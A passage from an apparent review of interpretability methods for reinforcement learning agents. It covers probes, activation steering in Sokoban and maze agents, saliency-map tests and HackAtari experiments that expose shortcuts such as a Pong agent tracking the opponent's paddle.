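These experiments also show that a surrogate can play well without behaving like the agent. In Lunar Lander, the tree chose the same action as the DQN agent in 78% of states and earned 46% of its return. Logistic regression agreed in only 73% of states but earned 198%. In the earlier SILVER experiments, a logistic regression that agreed with a Ms. Pac-Man agent 82.9% of the time played badly, while a tree that agreed with a Road Runner agent only 54.7% of the time scored higher than the agent.

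A surrogate can agree with the agent in most states and still score poorly if the few disagreements come at critical moments, which is why VIPER weights states by how much a mistake there could reduce the return. A high score with low agreement is more of a problem for explanation. *ReShap* treats return as the main measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the agent with something simpler, but for someone who wants to understand the agent, a surrogate with twice its return describes a different and better policy. Some disagreements may be harmless, since different actions can have the same effect in a given state, but a researcher would have to check that case by case.

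### Programs that are the policy

In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) searched directly for short programs that schedule work in a factory. They were not copying an agent, so the question of agreement does not arise. Each job is a sequence of operations that need particular machines, each machine handles one operation at a time, and the aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible.

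Factories often use simple dispatching rules for this, such as "do the shortest operation first". The programs choose between five of these rules at each step, based on five features: how evenly the load is spread across machines (LD), the share of machines that are free (AM), the share of operations that are available (AO), and two measures of how balanced the remaining work is (JD and ST). One program the method found is:

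```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD - 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO - 0.84 JD - 1.84 ST > 0:
    choose the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO - 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:
    choose the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    choose the shortest operation
```

If all five features are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.133, the second is 0.307, and the program switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining. A condition built from a weighted sum can compare several features at once, which avoids the staircase problem. But it is harder to understand than a single threshold, and its weights can be misleading when features are correlated, like the coefficients in the maze study.

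To find a program, Hu and colleagues make random changes to its structure, tune the weights of each new version by trial and error guided by a statistical model (Bayesian optimisation), and keep the best. They compared the finished schedules with the shortest ones known:

| Method | Extra time, 15 jobs on 15 machines | Extra time, 100 jobs on 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Best single dispatching rule for each problem | 17.7% | 7.7% |
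| Neural network that chooses between the rules | 17.0% | 7.1% |
| Program | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Conventional solver with a one-hour limit | 0.02% | 3.9% |

The programs beat the network on every set of problems, even with 100 training episodes against the network's 10,000. So in this task, making the policy readable didn't reduce performance. But the programs and the network also learned in different ways, so the experiment doesn't show that programs are better in general. The reward arrives only when the schedule is complete, which makes learning hard for PPO, the network's training algorithm. The program search compares only complete schedules, and a network trained by a similar search might have done better too.

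Hu and colleagues limit the programs to a depth of four. Deeper programs can perform better, but they soon become too long to follow. They also train a new program for each scheduling problem, so a factory manager could read exactly how the program arrived at today's schedule but might have to read a different one for tomorrow's jobs.

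## Testing whether the network represents the features

A surrogate model can imitate an agent by using a distance that the agent's network never computes. To find out whether the network represents a feature, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the feature from the network's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). If the probe succeeds, the network contains the information in an accessible form, but the agent may not act on it. Testing whether it does usually means changing the activations.

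### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the network of a Door Key agent contains the distance to the door. While the agent plays, a program saves the activations of one layer at every step, along with the true distance from the simulator. The researcher sets some episodes aside and uses the others to fit a linear model:

$$\hat{f} = w \cdot z + b$$

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and $\hat{f}$ is the predicted distance. For a yes/no feature, such as "the door is locked", the probe is a logistic regression.

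The probe is judged by its score on the episodes set aside. For a quantity like distance, the score is usually R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the feature's variance. If the distances have a variance of 25 and the probe's mean squared error is 5, R² is 0.8. Always guessing the average distance scores 0, and a probe that does worse scores below 0. Setting aside whole episodes rather than random steps avoids the overlap that made the test in the StarCraft study too easy.

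Researchers keep probes simple because a large probe could compute the distance from the positions of the agent and the door. Its success would then be only weak evidence that the agent's network represents the distance.

### What to compare the score with

McGrath and colleagues point out that a network can't add information about a position. It can only make the information already in its input easier to read. A high probe score therefore means little until the researcher has trained the same kind of probe on the raw input for comparison. Two other common controls are a probe on an untrained network and a probe trained to predict random or shuffled values.

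Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, shows why these controls matter. The study covers world models, networks that learn to predict the next frames of a game so that an agent can train on the predictions. These are the R² values for a world model called IRIS in the Atari game Breakout:

| Probe trained on | Paddle position | Game score | Ball's horizontal position |
|---|---|---|---|
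| Raw pixels | 0.999 | 1.000 | −1.31 |
| Untrained network | −1.14 | −1.18 | −1.21 |
| IRIS | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.85 |

The first row shows that a linear probe can read the paddle and the score straight from the screen, so their high scores inside the network are weak evidence that IRIS represents the game. Only the ball's position was easier to read from the network than from the screen. The pixel probe for the ball did much worse than guessing the average, which suggests that it overfitted, so a better-tuned probe might narrow the gap.

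A low score also needs a comparison, because the network might have been unable to represent the feature. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents on 153 small tasks, each with a hidden state that the agent had to track. In 106 of the tasks, a linear probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. The same type of network learned to track the state when Allchin trained it on the correct answers, so the agents had failed to learn something their networks could represent. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed the conclusion in only three of the 106 tasks.

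### A readable feature can go unused

Imagine a Door Key network whose last layer has two activations. One is the distance to the door, and the other is 1 if the door is red and 0 if it is blue. The agent toggles the door when this score is above zero:

$$3 - 2 \times \text{distance} + 0 \times \text{colour}$$

A probe would read the door's colour with perfect accuracy, but the colour never affects the action because its weight in the score is zero. Real networks often keep information that doesn't affect their actions, because nothing in training forces them to discard it.

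Allchin found something close to this in trained agents. In one task, chance decides whether the agent or a random process adds the next 0 or 1 to a sequence, and the agent earns a reward if the sequence ends in 101. A probe could read the agent's progress from the network well, although the agents played far from optimally. Allchin then shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different state, and checked whether the agent's preferred symbol changed to match. Across five training runs, it did so in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for a random shift of the same size. In two of the runs, the edit did no better than the random shift, so those agents apparently did not use the state that the probe could read, although they were trained the same way as the agents that did.

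Studies of larger models have found similar results. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports only a weak overlap in language models between the internal features that a probe weights most and those that most affect the model's answer. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examined models that control robots from images and instructions. In one of them, removing an internal feature chosen for its match with a concept left the success rate at 93%, while removing one chosen because it tracked the robot's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points.

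*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), also about robot models, suggests three grades of claim. A feature is weakly decodable if a probe can read it in situations like those the probe was trained on, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works when the researcher changes the input in ways that change the feature. It is steerable if editing it changes what the model does. Most early studies of game-playing agents showed only weak decodability.

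### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues' 2021 study of AlphaZero was one of the first to use probes on a large scale. Their concepts are functions of the board, which they computed on positions from 100,000 games drawn at random from an archive of human play. After removing duplicates, they trained most probes on 100,000 positions and kept another 30,000 for the final test. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and for many saved versions from a training run of one million steps. As controls, they trained one probe on the network's input and another to predict random numbers.

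Many concepts became easier to read from the network at around 32,000 steps, only 3% of the way through training. The R² for the overall score that the chess engine Stockfish gives a position was very low at first, began to rise after 16,000 steps and did not level off until 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, it was above 0.75 once the input had passed through ten blocks.

Different concepts were easiest to read at different depths in the network. Information about checks and possible queen captures built up over the early blocks. Probe accuracy for whether the opponent threatened checkmate kept rising through the whole network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without AlphaZero's search. For Stockfish's overall measure of threats, accuracy peaked early and then fell sharply, so probing only the last layer would have missed this information. Later blocks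 may have used and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The probes may have caused some of the low scores, because they could give weight to only a few of the 16,384 activations in each block. If the network marks a capturable queen at the square it occupies, such a probe may learn only the most common squares and miss the rest. Concepts involving pawns scored worst, possibly for this reason, since there are more pawns than any other piece.

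McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from the concepts, using a weighted sum squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. When the inputs were only the differences between the two sides' counts of each piece, the weights settled after 128,000 training steps close to the values chess players traditionally give the pieces. With broader concepts, material mattered from about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik reached a similar view from samples of games. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had a crude sense of material, and that the main advance between 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety.

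As in the regression on maze distances, these weights can shift between correlated concepts, and the network may compute its estimate in another way.

### When probes and behaviour disagree in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero agent on a 9-by-9 board. They tested for nine concepts, all patterns taught to new players, both inside the network and in play. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces.

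For the probes, they generated 2,500 boards per concept, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way. The shuffled boards held the same information but no longer made sense as Hex positions. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on shuffled ones, so a probe with accuracies of 95% and 70% would have a selectivity of 25 points.

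The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept, on which the agent could win only by using the pattern. Two concepts involve cells that are pointless to fill, and for these the agent passed if it left the cells empty.

By the end of training, the agent used all seven of the useful patterns to win, and probes could read them from the network. But the two kinds of test disagreed in three ways:

- Behaviour improved before the probes did. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible moves, and the network learns to imitate the search. The search seems to have found the right moves first, so the whole agent could use a bridge before its network represented one.
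- The agent learned to use two patterns called ladders, but their selectivity was low. They lie along the edges of the board and have few possible layouts, so a probe could recognise them even on shuffled boards. The low selectivity came from an easy control task and doesn't show that the network lacked the concept.
- The agent still filled pointless cells in 25% of the tests. Probe scores for these concepts were also lower, so the network may represent them poorly. However, a slow win earns the same reward as a quick one, so an agent that recognised a pointless cell would have little reason to avoid it once it was winning.

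Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it seems. In every test of a useful pattern, the opponent was about to complete a chain, so the agent might pass just by blocking such chains in general. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this. They also did not check whether the agent misplays a pattern on the boards where the network fails to represent it.

### Reading and rewriting plans in Sokoban

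In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made that connection by editing the activations of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They asked whether the agent, which has no built-in model of the game, had learned to plan. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network has three layers with memory. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move.

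They looked for two features of each square:

- Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both features depend on what the agent does later, so a program can compute them only after the episode has ended. If the network represents them at the start of the episode, it contains something like a plan.

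The smaller probes took as input only the 32 numbers for the square in question, so with five possible answers they had 160 weights. The larger probes took a 3-by-3 patch of squares and had 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained both kinds on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Because the right answer for most squares is "never", they calculated an F1 score for each answer separately and averaged the five.

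Probes on the network did far better than probes on the raw board. The larger probes hardly improved on the smaller ones, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square. The comparison with the raw board favors the network a little, since a probe given at most nine squares cannot find a route, while the network's numbers for one square can depend on the whole board. Making the agent stand still for five steps before its first move gave better evidence of planning. Over the 15 extra updates this allowed, the plans the probes read out matched the agent's later moves more and more closely.

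To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues rewrote them. Each probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each answer k. Adding that list to the activations g at square (x, y) pushes the network towards representing answer k there:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In some levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in others they were for a box. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In each level, they added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. They compared these edits with adding random vectors of similar size.

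| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than a probe score. If the probes had found information that the agent doesn't use, adding their vectors would have had no more effect than adding random ones. As predicted, the edits also led the agent to a complete solution by an unusual route, a result that is hard to produce by just disrupting the network. By contrast, when Zhang shifted activations inside IRIS, he tested only whether larger shifts changed the predictions more, which larger shifts in almost any direction would probably do.

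The random vectors still worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set to another. The agent has only two routes, so anything that happens to keep it off the short one can count as a success. The box results in layer 3 are the most convincing because random vectors almost never worked there.

Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The versions whose plans were easier to read gained more from extra thinking time. This fits their account, but it is weaker evidence than the edits because many abilities improve together during training.

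### The channels that track the cheese

The maze-solving mouse is a useful case because its network contains information that the agent often fails to act on. Halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues examined each channel as they moved the cheese, and found 11 in which the high activations followed it.

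They had found the first of these, channel 55, through a simpler experiment. In the online post about the project, Mini and colleagues describe subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Adding the vector did almost nothing. Subtracting the vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was in about the same place. One of the researchers proposed that subtracting it hides the cheese at that location, which would explain all three results.

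To check what the 11 channels contribute, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should affect the mouse's behaviour only when the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the location differed and in 11% when it was the same. The channels therefore mostly carry the location of the cheese, but they also carry something else that has a small effect on behaviour.

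The researchers could also steer the mouse by raising a single activation in channel 55, one of 32,768 activations in that part of the network. The mouse then often walked to the matching place in the maze. On 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, the average probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square was about 0.65, or about 0.70 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.65 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 1% of the time. Steering worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner.

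Channel 55 still tracks the cheese outside the top-right area used in training, so a failure to represent the cheese's location doesn't explain why the mouse walks past it. When the researchers swapped in activations from a maze with cheese far from the top-right corner, the mouse ignored that location, just as it often ignores real cheese there.

Channels near the end of the network behave differently. When the total in channel 73 was high at a decision square, the mouse went right 98% of the time, both in mazes like those from training and in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In the first kind, the path to the cheese also led right 98% of the time. In the second, it led right only 33% of the time, while the path to the corner usually led right. A probe trained on the original mazes could have mislabelled this channel "the cheese is to the right" despite near-perfect accuracy on them.

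Channel 121 does the same for upward moves, and editing it changes the mouse's behaviour. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually a mistake, setting the channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%.

Together, these results indicate that at least part of the problem arises between the middle of the network, which still locates the cheese correctly, and the end, whose output often directs the mouse to the corner. A reader of the post asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation when it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that "motivation" was shorthand for any part of the computation that draws the mouse to a target. But the reader's description fits the evidence better, since the channel encodes the cheese's location whether or not the mouse goes there.

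### Features nobody thought to look for

A probe can test only for a feature that someone has already defined. An agent might rely on a feature that chess or Sokoban players have no name for, and even many successful probes for other features would not reveal it.

A probe's mistakes can be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search plays out such exchanges before scoring a position, while AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate the position mid-exchange. The researchers had not set out to find this difference.

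In a small network, researchers can also inspect every channel. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did this by hand for the 96 channels of a similar Sokoban network, and found 59 that hold planned paths and 21 that they could not interpret. When they stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The probes had found real plans, but the channels describe those plans better. Editing the channels directly changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing along the directions found by probes, with success rates of 86.3% against 82.5% for box movements and 53.2% against 20.7% for the agent's own movements.

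Larger networks have too many activations for this, so researchers use *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rewrite activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used them to find features in networks trained to solve mazes, and showed that changing these features altered the solutions predictably. The method doesn't need a list of concepts in advance, but a person still has to work out what each feature means, as with concepts found by clustering.

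None of these methods is guaranteed to find every part of the network that responds to a feature, but an edit can show that some are missing. Mini and colleagues compared the effect of their edits with that of placing real cheese on the same squares. The real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network, which the researchers had not found, must also respond to it.

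## Changing the environment to test what the agent relies on

A researcher can test what a trained agent relies on by moving an object in the game, hiding it or altering a rule, then letting the agent play and checking whether its behaviour changes. Editing a network's activations can also show that an agent acts on what its network represents, but it requires access to the network and some idea of where to look, while changing the game doesn't. Grietzer and Turner used this method on a small scale when they edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese.

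### Setting up a test

Suppose someone claims that a Door Key agent recognises the door by its colour, which was yellow in every training level. A test has four steps:

1. State the claim as a feature and a behaviour. Here, the door's colour affects whether the agent walks up to the door and opens it.
2. Change that feature and hold everything else fixed. A blue door should stand in the same place, in the same grid, with the same time limit.
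3. Write down the expected result before running anything. If the claim is right, the agent will open blue doors less often than yellow ones. If it is wrong, the rates will be about equal.
4. Run the agent on the same levels with and without the change, and compare.

The second step can be hard because changing one object may require changing another. In MiniGrid, a key opens only doors of its own colour, so an agent with a yellow key can't open a blue door even if it recognises the door. A researcher who recolours the door therefore has to recolour the key too, and a drop in performance could then come from either change.

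To compare drops between games with different scoring, researchers can measure each score from the level of random play:

$$\text{PC} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{\lvert M - R \rvert}$$

Here PC is the performance change, M is the agent's score in the normal game, R is the score of random play, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the changed game. Suppose an agent averages 18 points in normal Pong and −15 in a changed version, and random play scores −20.7 in both. The agent's lead over random play shrinks from 38.7 points to 5.7, so PC is −85%. A PC of −100% means the agent plays no better than random.

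It helps to record both the score and the behaviour the claim describes, such as how often the agent opens the door. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes within an episode don't work well for agents with memory, because what these agents remember can affect how they respond.

### Three kinds of change

Atrey and colleagues sort changes by what they affect:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Property of interest | Example |
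|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene in a mirror |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes by accident | Moving the agent to a new position |

Most saliency maps rely on distorting the input. Blurring a patch of the screen, for example, produces an image that could never appear in the game, so we may learn little about how the network plays from its response to that image.

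A semantics-preserving change produces a real game position. If an agent has learned to aim at gaps in a wall, it should aim at them wherever they are, so shifting the wall sideways is a fair test of whether it has. Whether a change preserves the relevant property depends on the claim being tested, since the shift preserves "there is a gap in the wall" but not "the gap is on the left".

"Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for a change that affects more than the researcher intended. For example, moving the agent to test whether its position matters also changes its distance from every enemy.

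The Door Key test needs a change that deliberately alters the feature in the claim and nothing else important, but the table has no row for this kind of change. Atrey and colleagues make changes like this themselves, for instance by replacing the score shown on the screen.

### The evidence behind published saliency claims

Atrey and colleagues also reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps. In 90 papers that cited the main methods, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, drawn from 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers took the marked areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. They gave further evidence for only three claims. For one, they used more saliency maps from other runs, and they tested the other two by changing the picture, for example by adding an object.

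Greydanus and colleagues' account of a strong Pong agent shows how such explanations arise. The agent won more than 95% of its games, often with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent couldn't return. While the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues reasoned that the agent hardly needs to watch the ball and the opponent because both move predictably. After the shot, the map centred on the ball, they thought because the paddles could no longer affect the outcome.

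This is plausible, but a map that marked the approaching ball would have been just as easy to explain, since the agent has to hit it. Making the ball's path less predictable would test this explanation. If Greydanus and colleagues are right, the agent should then attend more to the ball.

Other claims are too vague to test. One is that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it isn't clear what result would count against this. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims in a fixed form: object X is salient, so the agent has learned to represent Y, which results in behaviour Z. A claim in this form at least gives researchers something to change and something to measure.

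### Three claims put to the test

For their own experiments, Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can set every part of the game state. They trained agents with the algorithm A2C and looked for striking patterns in the agents' saliency maps. They then turned three of these patterns into claims and tested each claim with three types of saliency map.

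The best-known claim is about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled players open a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind it. Saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways with the tunnel intact. The tunnel's saliency fell when it moved left and rose when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The saliency depended on the tunnel's position and was not a general response to tunnels.

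Atrey and colleagues also tested a claim about Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, possibly because the game is so predictable that the agent could use the score to look up its next move. The researchers altered the score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changed how much reward the agent collected in the first 1,000 steps, usually because it died early. But the score's saliency changed over time in nearly the same way as in the normal game. Across the four alterations, the correlation between changes in saliency and reward was between 0.04 and 0.27.

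This result partly supports the saliency map. The map highlighted an object that has nothing to do with playing well, and the experiment confirmed that the object affected the agent's play. But the map didn't show which changes to the score would harm that play the most.

The last claim was that Amidar enemies become more salient as they get closer, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the relationship between distance and saliency was weak and inconsistent. The correlation was −0.28 for one of the five enemies, which is the expected direction, but +0.12 for another. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, all five correlations were between −0.07 and +0.04, so the −0.28 was probably a coincidence of that episode.

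In the tunnel and enemy experiments, the researchers measured saliency but not how the agent behaved. The results are good evidence that the saliency maps don't track tunnels or the distance to enemies, but the agent might still avoid nearby enemies. Testing this would require putting an enemy next to the player and recording whether the agent moves away. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for establishing them, and the score experiment supports both parts of that conclusion.

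### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, the SCoBots agent that Delfosse and colleagues examined used a decision tree that chose its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's. This is the clearest case of a shortcut that experiments then confirmed.

This works because the game makes the enemy follow the ball's height with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the heights was 99.6%, and the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was 99.5%. Kendall's correlation was 96.4%, which means that in about 98% of all pairs of recorded frames, the enemy was higher in the same frame as the ball. An agent that stays level with the enemy therefore stays nearly level with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the enemy is even more reliable as a guide than the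 ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

They built two versions of Pong to test a specific claim drawn from the tree. In *NoEnemy*, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In *LazyEnemy*, the opponent is visible but stops moving after returning the ball. When the opponent was invisible, the agents with trees dropped to the level of random play, although the ball was as easy to see as before. So did agents that had learned from pixels, including several trained with a different algorithm.

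Saliency maps of the pixel agents had not revealed this problem. They correctly marked the enemy's paddle, along with the ball and the agent's own paddle, much as one would expect for a sensible player. But a viewer would naturally assume that the agent watched the ball to return it and the enemy's paddle to aim past it, and nothing in the maps contradicts that.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the enemy from the list of objects, and the resulting agents played well in both normal Pong and *NoEnemy*. In the normal game, they scored about as well as agents that could see the enemy, so the shortcut had not improved scores. However, *NoEnemy* is a weak test of these agents, because hiding an object they never see leaves their input unchanged. Their success shows that they can play from the ball's position, but not that they would cope with other changes.

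An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also worked. Agents trained with it did not rely on the enemy, and they learned from more frequent successes. A beginner normally needs about 2,200 steps to score a point in Pong, but needed only about 820 with the extra reward.

An earlier experiment had hinted at this shortcut, which Delfosse and colleagues call previously unknown. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) trained agents in a custom version of Pong against two opponents. One always followed the ball, as the Atari opponent does. The other followed the ball only when it was approaching and otherwise moved at random. Agents facing the first opponent often won with the full 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training, while those facing the second never got above 15, even after 10,000 rounds. The paper suggests that the first group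 used the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. That fits the later finding, although an opponent that moves at random may also be harder to learn against for other reasons.

*Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes another way agents can depend on the Pong opponent. They perfect a shot that the built-in opponent can't return, aimed towards the top or bottom of the screen. This is closer to a real skill, but it also works only against that opponent.

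How strong a correlation must be before an agent exploits it probably varies by task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied this in agents trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to use a tool. Their prompts contained superficial cues that often went with the right choice. The agents relied on these cues more as the correlation grew stronger, and the effect largely disappeared below about 80%. The task is very different from Pong, so the threshold may not carry over, but a correlation above 99% is well within the range where these agents relied on the cues. As in Pong, a more informative reward removed the problem. It credited the agent for using a tool only when the task needed one, and performance didn't suffer.

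### Simplified games and human players

*NoEnemy* and *LazyEnemy* come from HackAtari, the tool that Delfosse and colleagues used in 2024 to remove the monkeys from Kangaroo. The tool changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. A larger HackAtari study in 2025 tested whether agents could handle changes that make a game easier or should make no difference, and compared the agents with 128 human players.

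The study's text refers to 50 game configurations, but its list contains 32 changes to 17 games, which makes 49 with the originals included. People played 15 of the changed versions, each from a different game.

All 12 types of agent were trained only on the normal games. Six learned from pixels with different algorithms. The other six all used PPO but received information about objects. Four of these saw masks marking where the objects are, one received a list of object positions, and one was SCoBots. Each agent played 30 episodes of each version, and the study reports the average of the middle half of the scores, which limits the influence of very good or bad runs.

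The drops were very large. The PPO agent that learned from pixels scored higher in only 6 of the 32 changed games. In the 15 that people also played, it lost more than 70% of its score in 11. The table shows some of these, along with results for SCoBots and for the best of the mask-based inputs in many of the games, a stack of separate object layers:

| Change | Pixels | Object layers | SCoBots |
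|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: ball and paddle turn red | 391 → 4 | 371 → 390 | 21 → 21 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 97 → 96 | 51 → 51 |
| Pong: enemy stops after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 19 → 17 | 16 → 17 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 19 | 30 → 41 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 1,154 → 0 | 720 → 108 |
| Frostbite: ice floes in easier positions | 301 → 9 | 278 → 28 | 1,931 → 70 |
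| Ms. Pac-Man: a different level | 7,225 → 357 | 6,211 → 294 | 3,620 → 90 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 1,800 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. With the traffic stopped, three of the six pixel agents scored 0 and a fourth scored less than 1. SCoBots scored 41, more than in the normal game, so the road could still be crossed.

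Giving agents information about objects almost completely solved the problem of colour changes, partly because an input that records only where the ball is doesn't change when the ball turns red. This information helped much less when the change affected how the game works. Every type of agent scored 0 or close to it in Kangaroo without the monkeys, and the agents with object layers lost nearly all of their score in the modified versions of Bank Heist, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man.

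SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in score, about 20%. This was much smaller than the pixel agents' drop, but SCoBots often started from lower scores. Before the change, they scored 21 in Breakout, compared with the pixel agent's 391, and nothing in Kangaroo. They also lost more than 95% of their score in Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, where they had been playing reasonably well. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence that readable relations make an agent robust in general.

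The failures weren't universal, either. In the shooting game Star Gunner, a DQN agent's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stayed still. An agent trained with IMPALA, an algorithm for training on many machines at once, scored 35 in Freeway without traffic and dropped only from 9 to 6 in *LazyEnemy*. Agents trained on the same game can rely on different things, so finding a shortcut in one agent doesn't prove that another has one.

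HackAtari has since become a standard way to test such agents. For example, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 normal Atari games and then evaluates them on HackAtari variants.

### Unfamiliar input or a shortcut?

These drops may not be evidence of shortcuts, because an agent might fail in a changed game simply because the screen looks unlike anything in its training. *NoEnemy* is open to this objection, since the agents had never seen a Pong screen with only one paddle. In Atrey and colleagues' terms, hiding the enemy is a distortion, because it changes the picture but not the game.

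Unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain these results, though. Turning all the bricks in Breakout red changes far more of the screen than recolouring the ball and paddle, yet the pixel agent's score rose slightly, from 391 to 413. In *LazyEnemy*, each object looks normal and only the relation between the enemy and the ball is new. The pixel agent's score collapsed, but the agent with object layers, trained with the same algorithm, still scored 17. There is also direct evidence that the tree agent depended on the enemy, because this was visible in its tree before anyone ran the test.

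The human scores help answer another part of the objection, that a change can lower an agent's score just by removing ways to earn points. In Seaquest, for example, players earn points by shooting enemies, so an agent will lose some points when there are none to shoot. Human scores show whether a good player can still do well. In the earlier HackAtari experiments, people scored about five times as much in Kangaroo without the monkeys and coconuts, so points were still available. In their later work on JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues say of the 2025 results that agents can fail even when a variant becomes easier for humans.

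People who have learned a game can therefore apply what they learned to a simpler version, while most of these agents could not. But people know about roads, balls and ladders before they start, and they can adjust while they play, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. The comparison is strong evidence that the agents did not learn the games as people do, but it doesn't show which feature an agent relied on instead.

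Identifying which feature an agent relies on requires a better control, such as the one Beylier and colleagues used in Breakout. In one test, they recoloured the bricks. In another, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, an area chosen to change a similar number of pixels. If an agent's performance drops much more after one change than the other, the amount of unfamiliar input can't be the reason. They ran both tests on ten agents for each of four algorithms, at every million steps of training, to also track how the agents' sensitivity developed.

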